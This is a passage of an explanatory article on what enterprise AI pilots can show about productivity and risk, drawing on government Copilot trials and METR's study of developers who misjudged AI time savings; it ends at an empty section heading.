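# What enterprise AI pilots can and cannot show about productivity and risk

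## What a pilot measures and what it is used to decide

A pilot is a time-limited trial of a tool in part of an organisation, run to inform a decision about the rest. Typically, an employer buys a few hundred licences for an AI product, gives them to some of its staff for two or three months, collects figures and opinions, and decides whether to give the product to everyone. Several governments have tested AI office assistants this way. The practice is much older than AI. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the manual British officials use to evaluate public programmes, describes a pilot as a way to test a policy's design and outcomes on a small scale before it is introduced more widely.

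These pilots test two kinds of product. An AI assistant suggests or drafts text or code while a person does the task, for instance by proposing the next sentence of an email. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent more fully as a system that makes plans, deals with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or handing work to other agents. People running a pilot have to monitor the two differently, because users normally see each of an assistant's suggestions before it is used but may see only an agent's finished work.

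Software companies supply much of the evidence on AI at work, partly because their systems log what everyone does. A developer who wants to change a team's shared program edits a copy and then submits a pull request, a set of code changes for colleagues to check before it joins the main program. In this check, called code review, another developer reads the changes, asks for corrections, and accepts or rejects the result. Pilots count pull requests because they are easy to count, but a pull request that fixes a spelling mistake adds as much to the total as one that replaces the payment system.

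### The decision and the five inferences behind it

At the end of a pilot, management must decide whether to extend the tool to everyone, at what cost, and with what safeguards. Most of the people affected were not in the trial, and they will be using the tool later, quite possibly in a newer version. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* therefore tells evaluators to ask whether early findings will hold at larger scale, over time and in other settings, and to record which AI model they tested. Getting from the pilot's figures to the decision takes five inferences.

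1. **From what users say to time actually saved.** Users report a perceived gain, the improvement they say the tool gave them. The measured gain is the improvement that appears when someone compares recorded outcomes with and without the tool.
2. **From time to value.** An hour saved is worth something only if the worker does something useful with it, and if the faster work is as good as the slower work was. The quantity of interest is the value gain: the increase in the worth of what a person produces, after they have changed which tasks they do.
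3. **From one worker to the organisation.** A developer who writes code twice as fast may send colleagues twice as many pull requests. Unless reviewing speeds up too, the requests queue, or the reviewers skim.
4. **From the pilot group to all staff.** Early users may be keener, more skilled or better suited to the tool than the people who would get it next.
5. **From a quiet trial to a safe rollout.** A pilot in which nothing went wrong may have been too small or too short for anything to go wrong in.

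Good evidence for one of these does not make up for missing evidence on another. A precise timing study, for example, provides no evidence on the fifth. Pilots can also make a tool look less useful than it is. *A systematic approach to experimenting with Gen AI* (Berndt, Englmaier and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, describes a "productivity J curve", in which output per worker first dips while an organisation adapts to a new technology and rises only later. A three-month trial could fall entirely within the dip.

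### Twenty people and one task

Suppose twenty people in a government department write briefing notes, and the department wants to know whether an AI assistant makes them faster. For each writer it would like to have two numbers: the minutes a note takes with the tool, and the minutes the same writer would have needed for the same note, in the same week, without it. The second number is the counterfactual, what would have happened to the same people and tasks without the tool. The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook for evaluators of development programmes, has a compact formula for the effect:

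α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

Y is the outcome, here minutes per note. P is 1 with the programme and 0 without it. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person at the same time, so the evaluator has to estimate the missing one from other people.

The department therefore draws lots to choose ten writers who get the tool, while the other ten carry on as before. This is a randomised trial, a study in which chance decides which people, teams or tasks get the tool. The ten writers without it are the control group. Quick writers and AI enthusiasts are as likely to land in one group as in the other, so any difference between the groups, apart from the tool, is due to chance. The figures below are invented.

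| Group | Minutes per note during the pilot, person by person | Average during the pilot | Average the month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 36, 40, 43, 45, 47, 49, 50, 53, 56, 61 | 48 | 60 |
| Without the tool | 41, 45, 49, 51, 53, 55, 57, 59, 63, 67 | 54 | 60 |

The tool group is six minutes faster on average, a saving of 11%. Suppose two of its ten members hardly ever opened the tool. Their times still belong in the average. Dropping them would mean the groups being compared were no longer the ones chosen by lottery, and people who ignore a tool probably differ from people who use it. A department that buys licences for everyone will also be buying them for people who ignore the tool. If the whole saving came from the other eight members, they saved an average of 7.5 minutes each, but the relevant figure for the purchase decision is the six-minute average across all ten.

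Luck could still have produced some of the gap. The standard deviation of times, the usual measure of spread, is 7.5 minutes in one group and 8.0 in the other. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference between the averages, is therefore √(7.5²/10 + 8.0²/10), or about 3.5 minutes. For groups this small, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.1 standard errors either side of the measured difference, from about one minute lost to about thirteen minutes saved. This is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, and intervals calculated this way will contain the true effect in 95 trials out of 100. So the department has not established that the tool saves any time, and it has not ruled out a saving of a fifth or more. With a hundred people in each group and the same spread, the interval would shrink to roughly four to eight minutes saved. The UK Government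 warns its evaluators that small samples can miss real effects and turn up false ones, and asks for larger samples where a decision is expensive, hard to reverse or potentially harmful.

Without the control group, the only estimate of the tool's effect would be the change in the ten tool users' average, which fell from 60 minutes before the pilot to 48 during it. That twelve-minute drop is twice the difference that the trial found, because the control group also got faster, from 60 minutes to 54, without the tool. Perhaps the department introduced a shorter template that month, or the subjects were easier because Parliament was in recess. If the subjects had been harder, the same before-and-after comparison would have hidden a real gain. The tool users' own records cannot separate the tool's effect from these other causes.

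A satisfaction score is worse evidence of time saved, because it measures how much users like the tool rather than how long their work takes. Suppose the ten users rate the tool 4.4 out of 5 and estimate that it saves them 15 minutes per note. They are comparing the note they wrote with one they never wrote, and such estimates can differ widely from the measured time. They might have given the same score if the tool had saved 12 minutes, or none. The control group cannot provide a comparison score, because it has no tool to rate. Satisfaction is still worth asking about, since staff tend to abandon tools they dislike.

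Letting people volunteer introduces a different fault, a selection effect, in which the people or tasks studied differ from those the conclusion is about. For example, the ten fastest writers might volunteer, having averaged 54 minutes before the pilot while the other ten averaged 66. If the template saves everyone six minutes and the tool saves its users six more, the volunteers end at 42 minutes and the rest at 60. Twelve minutes of that 18-minute gap existed before the pilot. Randomly assigning the tool among the volunteers would fix the comparison, but the result would still be about fast writers who like new software.

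The choice of comparison can determine whether a pilot is judged a success. The World Bank works through an invented pilot of subsidised health insurance in 100 villages. The government will extend the scheme nationally if it cuts yearly health spending by at least $9 per person, compared with what families would have spent without it. Most enrolled households are satisfied, but the decision depends on spending. They spend $6.60 less than they did two years earlier, so the scheme fails on that comparison. It passes when they are compared with neighbours who chose not to enrol, because they spend about $14 less, or $9.40 less after adjustment for recorded household characteristics. The same survey data therefore support both decisions, though neither comparison is sound. The first is distorted by a financial crisis that struck during the two years, and the second by the fact that families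 who enrolled were probably different from those who did not.

Even a proper control group needs to be described, because many office workers can now use a chatbot, on a phone if not on the office computer, and those without the tool being tested may well be using a different one. A trial against such a group measures what the new licence adds to the AI that staff already use. That is often what the buyer needs to know, but it is much smaller than the effect of AI on work. Under the UK Government's AI guidance, evaluators should document exactly what business as usual consists of before the trial starts.

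### Productivity

Economists, like the OECD, usually define productivity as the ratio of the volume of output to the volume of inputs such as labour and capital. Value produced per unit of cost is a better definition for deciding whether to buy a tool, because the tool may change what each unit of output is worth, which a volume measure would miss. National statisticians face the same problem with public services, and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) adjusts some of its output figures for changes in quality.

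Measuring value requires someone to judge the work, because people can also finish faster by being careless. In a hypothetical trial in the UK Government's guidance, civil servants with an AI tool spend 3 hours 15 minutes on a briefing note, and those without it spend 4 hours 55 minutes. An expert who does not know which notes had AI help then scores a random selection for accuracy and quality, and the two groups score 80% and 81%.

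An AI tool can cost more than its licence fee. If the six-minute saving per note is real and each writer produces 40 notes a month, the tool frees four hours of each writer's time. Those hours are worth £120 if the writer's time costs £30 an hour and the writer spends them on work worth at least that much. The licence costs £25 a month, which leaves £95 before other costs. But if supervisors have learned that assisted notes contain odd mistakes and now spend four more minutes checking each one, their extra time, at £45 an hour, also costs £120. The department then loses £25 a month on each writer. A pilot that timed only the writers would miss this loss and be recorded as a success, because the writers are 11% faster.

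### Risk

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives a near-identical definition. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply the probability by the severity.

If one assisted note in 2,000 carries an invented statistic past every check and into a minister's speech, and each such error costs £20,000 to put right, the expected cost is £10 per note. If the time saved is worth only £3 per note, the tool is a bad purchase, but the pilot will probably not reveal this. Ten writers each producing 40 notes a month for three months would write 1,200 notes, and the chance that none contains such an error is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,200, or about 55%. If a thousand writers used the tool at the same rate, the department should expect twenty such errors every month.

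Harms, like benefits, need to be compared with what would have happened without the tool. People also invent statistics or copy them wrongly, and NIST notes that managing the risks of a system meant to assist or replace human work requires some human baseline. If unaided writers let the same error through once in 4,000 notes, the tool is responsible for only half of the £10, but that half is still more than the tool saves.

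Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size can treat a certain loss of £10 on every note and a rare loss of £20,000 as the same. A department can budget for the first. If the rare harm is a death or the leak of a national database, many organisations would refuse the risk whatever the calculation showed, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable in its circumstances. The probability may also change during use. NIST notes that some risks are latent at one stage and grow at a later one. For example, a supervisor who checks every line in the first month of a pilot may read only the headings after a thousand notes without errors.

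## How large office-assistant pilots were run

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams, Excel and PowerPoint. It drafts emails and documents, summarises meetings, and answers questions using the files and messages its user has permission to open. Companies that try it rarely publish more than a headline figure. Several governments have also published their methods, response rates and known weaknesses, so their reports are the best public record of how such pilots are run.

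Australia ran the earliest of the four pilots described here, and its Digital Transformation Agency reported on it in *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024). In Britain, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a trial across twelve public bodies. Two of the twelve also published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The three British results therefore overlap and should not count as three independent confirmations.

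| Pilot | Dates | Licences | Who got them | Responses | Comparison group | Headline time saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency, Australia | January to June 2024 | About 5,765 | Volunteers and staff picked by their agencies | 1,556 before the trial, 831 after | None | About an hour a day on certain tasks |
| Government Digital Service, UK | 30 September to 31 December 2024 | 20,000 | Staff of twelve bodies, in proportion to workforce | 7,115 (36%) | None | 26 minutes a day |
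| Department for Business and Trade, UK | October to December 2024 | 1,000 | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | 300 diaries (32%) | Eleven non-users, for interviews and observed tasks only | Up to 1.3 hours per task |
| Department for Work and Pensions, UK | October 2024 to March 2025 | 3,549 | Volunteers and nominees, first come, first served | 1,716 (48%) | 2,535 non-users (27% of those invited) | 19 minutes a day |

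### The Australian hour

Australian agencies issued Copilot licences at different times between January and April 2024, so some staff had half as long with the tool as others. Participants either volunteered or were picked by their agencies, and 73% of those who answered the first survey were already optimistic about Copilot, according to the evaluation's *Appendix B*. Only 330 people completed both the first and last surveys. The agency attributed the drop in responses partly to fatigue, since many departments were running their own evaluations at the same time.

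The respondents also differed from the public service as a whole. According to the chapter on *Methodological limitations*, service delivery staff make up about a quarter of the workforce but were 4% of the final respondents, while IT staff make up 5% of the workforce but were 22% of respondents.

In the last survey, 69% of respondents agreed that Copilot made them faster and 61% that it improved their work. Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024) reported the result that most people heard. In *Key insights*, the agency itself made the narrower claim that respondents estimated savings of about an hour a day on each of a few tasks, such as summarising documents and writing first drafts. It called these figures a likely upper bound because they assume that people do the tasks every day.

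The estimates cannot all describe an ordinary day. For an official who did all nine tasks in the survey, the averages add up to more than six hours, which is most of a working day. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* pointed out that two-thirds of participants used Copilot a few times a week or less, so they can hardly have saved an hour with it every day.

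The exact time saving may matter less to the purchase decision than it seems, because even a small one could cover the licence fee if the time went to more valuable work. The Australian Treasury's separate evaluation did not quantify time savings. Its evaluators calculated that a mid-ranking official would have to move about 13 minutes a week to more valuable work to cover the fee, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. In the main trial, 41% of respondents believed that Copilot let them spend more time on higher-value work.

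### Twenty-six minutes a day

The British cross-government trial was much larger. The twelve organisations had used at most 300 licences in earlier pilots, and each now took at least 1,000. The Government Digital Service gathered usage figures from Microsoft's dashboard for 14,500 of the 20,000 licence holders, held five focus groups, and surveyed users near the end of the trial. The trial had no comparison group without the tool. It also lasted less than three months for many people, because some licences arrived only at the end of October and Christmas disrupted December.

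In the survey, users estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts averaged the midpoints of the bands, counting the top band as 60 minutes, and got 26 minutes. More than a third of users reported saving over half an hour, while 17% noticed no clear saving. Users rated their satisfaction with the tool at 7.7 out of 10, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it.

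People who used Copilot seem to have been more likely to answer the survey. Only 2% of respondents said they had not used it at all, while the dashboard showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two measures differ slightly, but not enough to explain the whole gap.

### How 26 minutes became two weeks

The Government Digital Service added that users could save 13 days if the same saving continued for a full working year. On the day of publication, the UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* turned this into "nearly 2 weeks" per person, and into the equivalent of giving 1,130 people a full year back. Neither document gives the length of the working year, but 230 days reproduces both results:

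26 minutes × 230 days ≈ 100 hours ≈ 13 days of 7½ hours

20,000 people × 13 days ÷ 230 days ≈ 1,130 years of work

Thirteen working days is more than two and a half working weeks, so the press release understated its own figure, perhaps because someone read them as calendar days. This minor error matters less than the assumptions behind the multiplication.

One assumption is that all 20,000 people saved as much time as 7,115 of them reported saving. According to a note in the press release, the savings are averaged across all 20,000, but nearly two-thirds of those people never gave an estimate. If the inactive fifth of licence holders saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the respondents who used the tool, the average would fall to about 21 minutes a day, the 13 days to fewer than 11, and the 1,130 years to about 920. Even that is generous, because anyone who opened Copilot once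 in a month counts as active.

The conversion also treats users' estimates as measurements, although people can misjudge how much time they save. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, published figures that allow a rough check. Its licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each action would have to save nearly 23 minutes. Summarising a long meeting might save that much, but tidying an email would not. Other departments may have used Copilot more.

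The yearly estimate assumes that the saving measured in autumn lasts all year, but take-up within Word and Outlook had fallen from its peak by December. The estimate could also be too low, because some users expected to gain more as they learned, and counting every saving above an hour as exactly 60 minutes lowers the average.

Finally, a few minutes saved on each of several emails do not give anyone a free day for other work, and the Government Digital Service could not establish how people spent the time they saved. Some evidence suggests that reported time savings are a poor guide to output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of workers, found a correlation of 0.008 between the time respondents said they saved and the change they reported in how much they produced, which means the two had almost no linear relationship.

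The Government Digital Service cautioned readers to consider its self-reported figures alongside other research on the value of such savings. The number was later repeated without this caution. A ministerial statement credited the experiment with "a robust methodology" (UK Parliament, 2025), and Microsoft cited the 1,130 years to its customers as a sign that AI can bring a measurable return quickly. The same arithmetic appears in Government Transformation's *Government coders save 28 days a year with AI tools*, which converts a saving of nearly an hour a day in a trial of coding assistants into 28 working days a year.

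Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, reported that England's health service was extending Copilot to half a million people after a 30,000-person trial with reported savings of 43 minutes a day.

### Diaries and observed tasks at Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade asked for more detail, having licence holders keep a diary of every task they did with Copilot during one week in November 2024. For each task, they noted how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without it. They recorded 1,424 tasks.

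Adjusting for the answers to those last two questions greatly reduced the estimated savings. If someone spent half an hour on a picture and then discarded it, or made it only because Copilot made it possible, the analysts counted the half hour as time lost. The average saving per task fell from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis and from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for brainstorming. Image generation went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The adjustment may penalize new tasks too heavily, since some were presumably worth doing, but without it the analysts would have counted time saved on work that existed only because of Copilot.

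The department then watched eleven people do assigned tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the outputs from 1 to 5 without knowing which had AI help. The table shows these results beside those from the diaries.

| Task | Diary: satisfied | Diary: hours saved, before and after adjustment | Observed time, with and without Copilot | Observed accuracy, with and without Copilot |
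|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | At least 74% | 1.6 → 0.8 | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4.0 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | At least 74% | 0.2 → 0.2 | 7:30 and 7:43 | 4.3 and 4.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | At least 74% | 2.0 → 0.6 | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Making slides | 54% | 0.8 → 0.0 | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Generating images | At least 74% | 1.5 → −0.5 | Not observed | Not observed |
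| Scheduling | 57% | 0.0 → −0.6 | Not observed | Not observed |

The diaries and the observed tasks conflicted most on spreadsheets. Diarists were mostly satisfied and believed they had saved time, but the observed Copilot users were slower and less accurate than the people without it. On slides, the observed Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner but produced much worse work, and diarists were less satisfied with Copilot than on any other task. Image tasks were not observed, but diarists were satisfied with Copilot on them even though the adjusted diary estimates showed a loss of time.

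Each of these comparisons had at most three people per group, and one skilled Excel user could have reversed the spreadsheet result. The department acknowledged this, but still concluded that bias in the diaries was small because the sessions followed similar trends. Eleven people are too few to support that conclusion, particularly when two of the four tasks showed the opposite trend.

The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. Some users said they used the time for strategic work, and others for a training session or a lunchtime walk. Measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on it, so the evaluation could easily have missed a real gain.

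The department could also have run a better test. It gave about 300 of the licences to staff drawn at random within each directorate and grade, so it could have used the staff who were not drawn as a control group, asking both groups the same questions or comparing their work. Instead, it used the draw to make its users more representative. This only partly worked, because the randomly chosen staff held 30% of the licences but returned 18% of the diaries. About one in six of them took part, compared with one in three volunteers.

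### Comparison with non-users at Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions made the only large comparison between people with Copilot and people without it. In February 2025 it surveyed everyone with a licence, and in March it surveyed a random sample of other staff with a similar mix of grades and business areas. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. This improved on the other surveys because respondents did not have to imagine how long the work would have taken without Copilot, but they still answered from memory. The department also fixed its analysis plan before collecting the data, which reduces the risk that it searched the data for a good result.

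Users were 10 minutes ahead of non-users (95% confidence interval 7 to 12). The analysts then used regression to estimate the difference between users and non-users with similar recorded characteristics. Adjusting for grade, gender, age, type of job, health and part of the organisation barely changed the estimate, but it rose to 19 minutes (17 to 22) when they also adjusted for interest in AI.

The published figure therefore depends heavily on one adjustment. The department argues that people keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, so the raw comparison hides part of their gain. This is possible, but the department took no measurements before the trial, and it waited until users had had Copilot for months to ask how interested they had been at the start. People who came to like Copilot may remember being keener than they were. The two groups also differed far more in interest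 than in grade or age, which leaves the regression with fewer similar people to compare. The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for these problems.

The department's 19 minutes is close to the average of its eight separate estimates, which run from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and is not a total for the day. Those estimates add up to more than two and a half hours. When the department asked users directly about their whole daily saving, 30% said more than an hour. Applying the cross-government trial's method to those answers would give an average of about 37 minutes. The department's 19 minutes and the cross-government trial's 26 therefore measure different quantities, and neither is a stricter version of the other.

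The licences went only to staff in central offices. The department says Jobcentre staff, who deal with the public, had no access during the trial. This is hard to reconcile with the UK government's press release, which quotes one of the department's work coaches as a participant in the cross-government trial. Either way, the evaluation shows little about what Copilot would do for frontline staff.

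### Uptake, uses and accessibility

The pilots provide much stronger evidence on who used the tool and for what, partly because some of it comes from Microsoft's logs, which don't depend on anyone's memory. In the cross-government trial, about 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once in 30 days. At the Department for Business and Trade, 64% used it in an average week and 30% on an average working day. These figures are compatible, but a buyer who hears only that "adoption was 80%" may imagine something closer to daily use.

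Staff in every pilot used Copilot mainly for meetings, emails, summaries and drafts. In the Government Digital Service's trial, take-up reached 71% in Teams but 23% in Excel and 24% in PowerPoint. Staff seem to have found where Copilot was weak. An employer could use this pattern to decide which jobs to license first without knowing how much time anyone saved.

Disabled and neurodivergent staff described benefits that an average saving would not show. A deaf or hard-of-hearing person no longer had to concentrate on every word of a meeting, because the summary would include what they missed. Users with dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said the tool made it easier to write or follow a discussion. At Business and Trade, neurodivergent users were also more likely than others to recommend the tool. The analysts tested many such differences, and a few would appear significant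 by chance, but similar accounts came from all three British evaluations.

Most respondents liked Copilot. At Business and Trade, 72% were satisfied, and at Work and Pensions, 95% were very or somewhat satisfied. Enthusiasm among volunteers explains some of this, but perhaps not all, because the randomly chosen users at Business and Trade who returned diaries were about as satisfied as the volunteers.

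### Pilots in 2026

Public-sector pilots that test an office assistant against a random control group are still hard to find. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) at least uses records rather than recollection. It covers two Brazilian government offices that introduced AI together with a structured training method. Average processing time fell from 17.9 days to 14.7 in one office and from 34 to 17 in the other, and the number of documents produced per case held steady or grew.

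The study attributes the shorter times to the new method because each office kept the same team and worked under the same rules in both years. Easier cases or a smaller backlog could still have shortened the times, as the new template did for the briefing-note writers in the earlier example. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the training.

*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, describes a field experiment on Copilot by Dillon and colleagues with 7,137 workers in 66 large firms. Workers with Copilot spent 31% less time on email and finished documents 5 to 25% faster. The review lists no result for the quality of what they wrote.

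## Why workers misjudge the time AI saves them

Most of the time savings reported in those office pilots were users' own estimates, and only the Department for Business and Trade checked any of them against measured times, for eleven people. A trial in early 2025 compared software developers' estimates with their time records more rigorously. The developers believed AI had saved them time, but they had taken longer with it. Their tools are now well out of date, so the result is a poor guide to how much current tools help, but it is still the most direct evidence on how well people can judge that help for themselves.

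### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

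Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes, mostly of two hours or less. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. This produced 136 tasks where AI was allowed and 110 where it was not. Because the developers set the list before the coin flips, nobody could look more productive by splitting one task into several. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

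| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI was available |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% more) |

The developers timed their own active work on each task, first up to the pull request and then on any corrections after code review. They usually also recorded their screens. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' notes, so bad timekeeping does not explain the result.

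A simple comparison of averages gives a larger slowdown, of 34%. Part of that was luck, because the coin flips had sent slightly harder tasks to AI. By the developers' forecasts, the AI tasks would have taken 116 minutes each without AI, and the others 106. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

T is the time the task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The estimated change in time, e^β − 1, was an increase of 19%. The interval is wide because there were so few developers. The true slowdown could be trivial or could turn a two-hour task into nearly three hours.

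The outside experts could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast, but their forecasts were less accurate than the developers'. None of the 54 machine learning experts predicted a slowdown.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help, and much of what they knew was not written down, so the AI could not use it. The projects were also large and complicated. The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. The fifth cause was the misjudgement itself, because developers who had noticed the AI slowing them down could have stopped using it.

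The evidence went against six other causes, including cheating, an unfamiliar editor and already outdated models. Nine more remained unclear, including lack of practice, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with it, but the one person who passed 50 hours was faster with AI than without. Becker and colleagues warned against reading much into these subgroup comparisons because each rests on little data.

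### What two participants remembered

One participant, who maintains a JavaScript version of much of a web browser, did 19 of the tasks, nine of them with AI, over about a month of weekends. The AI did not follow the project's conventions, went wrong after a few successes in a row, and got stuck on chores such as putting file names in alphabetical order. Getting it to write a batch of repetitive tests felt like a game and was more fun than typing them out, but the maintainer did not think it was faster. On the tasks without AI, the maintainer just wrote code for a familiar project. In retrospect, the maintainer was not surprised that working with AI had felt quicker but been slower.

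Another participant found the result plausible for early 2025 but expected it to be out of date within months, because the models had improved so much since. This developer admitted to opening social media while the AI was running and staying there long after it had finished, though less often during the trial than in ordinary work. Repeatedly correcting the same small faults in the AI's code also took time. METR's result is an average for the group, and the estimate for this developer alone ranged from a 40% speedup to a 200% slowdown, which is far too wide to show whether the developer's impression was wrong.

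Both developers wrote after they had learned the result, which may have coloured what they remembered.

### Where the error might come from

The developers recorded how long each task took but still misjudged the effect of AI because, like the briefing-note writers, they never saw how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. A belief can last when nothing contradicts it, and the developers' average estimate of the time saved fell only from 24% to 20% over the trial.

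Workers do not see how long a task would have taken without AI. This explains why their errors persist, but not why they would overestimate the time saved. In at least one trial, they underestimated it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that developers in a 2023 trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot put their gain at about 35%, when they had finished 56% faster.

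People may also be worse at predicting how long work will take with AI than without it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied short tasks such as naming Olympic medallists or doing simple sums. One group forecast how long the tasks would take, and another group did them, either alone or with a chatbot. The forecast for working alone was 99 seconds, close to the actual 94. The forecast for working with AI was 43 seconds, but the tasks took 86. The forecast saving was therefore 56 seconds, while the actual saving was about 8 seconds, which is small enough to be chance.

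This result counts against the explanation that workers misjudge savings because they can't see how long the work would have taken without AI, since people estimated that time well and the time with AI badly. But these were forecasts for tasks of under five minutes. A worker estimating last month's savings has to reconstruct both times from memory and could get either wrong.

A little experience with the chatbot seemed to worsen people's misjudgment. In another of the team's experiments, people first did two tasks, either alone or with the chatbot. Those who had used the chatbot were more inclined to believe AI was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone.

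#### Effort

Work that feels easier may also feel shorter. In a second paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI reduced the effort people reported on 15 of 24 tasks but reduced the time on only three. They suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. This explanation fits their data, but they did not test it directly by changing how hard a task feels while keeping its length the same. The forecasters had not done the tasks, so any confusion between effort and time must have come from their earlier use of AI.

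People who used AI did not always report less effort. When Yu and colleagues let people choose whether to use the chatbot, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who worked without it, perhaps because people turned to AI when they found a task hard.

The evidence from programmers is also mixed. In *Beyond Productivity* (2026), a study of everyday software work, developers' reported mental load rose only slightly with each extra minute of a task, so tiredness is a poor guide to how long a task took. But in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), an experiment with a 25-minute limit, the 62 people with AI reported slightly more mental demand than the 14 without it, and still rated their own performance higher. Some of METR's developers said that AI made the work easier, and others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, so they presumably benefited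 from it in some way, but Becker and colleagues listed accepting slower work because it was easier among the unclear causes.

Liking the tool explains at most part of the time savings people report. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers who could use GitHub Copilot. It found that 86% were satisfied, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Satisfaction correlated only weakly with reported savings (0.34).

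#### Waiting and checking

People may also leave parts of the job out of their estimates. Forecasters in Yu and colleagues' study expected a task with AI to take 43 seconds, but writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average, and reading and using the answer took another 38. In the team's other paper, forecasters expected AI to save more than two minutes on one logic puzzle. It added nearly two minutes instead, largely because people had to work through long, abstract answers.

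METR's recordings give a rough idea of how much forgotten waiting and reviewing could distort estimates in real work. When developers could use AI, they spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. If the developer forgot all the waiting and reviewing, about 15 minutes, the task would still seem to have taken 104 minutes. To believe AI had saved 20%, the developer would have to think it took 80. Forgotten prompting and idle time might account for some of the remaining 24 minutes, but forgotten waiting and reviewing cannot explain the whole error.

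Developers do notice, at least in general terms, that they spend time checking AI output. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. 69% thought they spent less time overall, and developers who answered both surveys also reported a shift towards verification. Some of them may have correctly weighed the time they saved against the time they spent checking.

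#### Questions with no room for a loss

Some questionnaires don't let people report that AI slowed them down. In the British cross-government trial of Copilot, the lowest available answer was "none or less than 5 minutes" saved. If half of a tool's users save 20 minutes a day and the other half lose 20, the true average is zero, but a form that records every loss as zero would show an average saving of 10 minutes.

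The same fault appears in research on developers. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 developers at a technology company and presented their perceived gains on a scale from 0% to 100%. Forty-four reported a gain of at least 25%. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) point out in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* that agree-or-disagree questions are ambiguous in a similar way. A developer who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity may have noticed no change, or may have become slower.

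Respondents may also say what they think others want to hear. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), 162 people estimated how long a one-day task would take with AI, and about 95% gave less than a day. The paper warns that optimism and the wish to give an acceptable answer could both have affected the figure.

Faulty questions can inflate survey results, but they did not cause the gap between perceived and measured speed in METR's trial. Its exit survey told developers to enter 2 if AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow.

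#### Expectation

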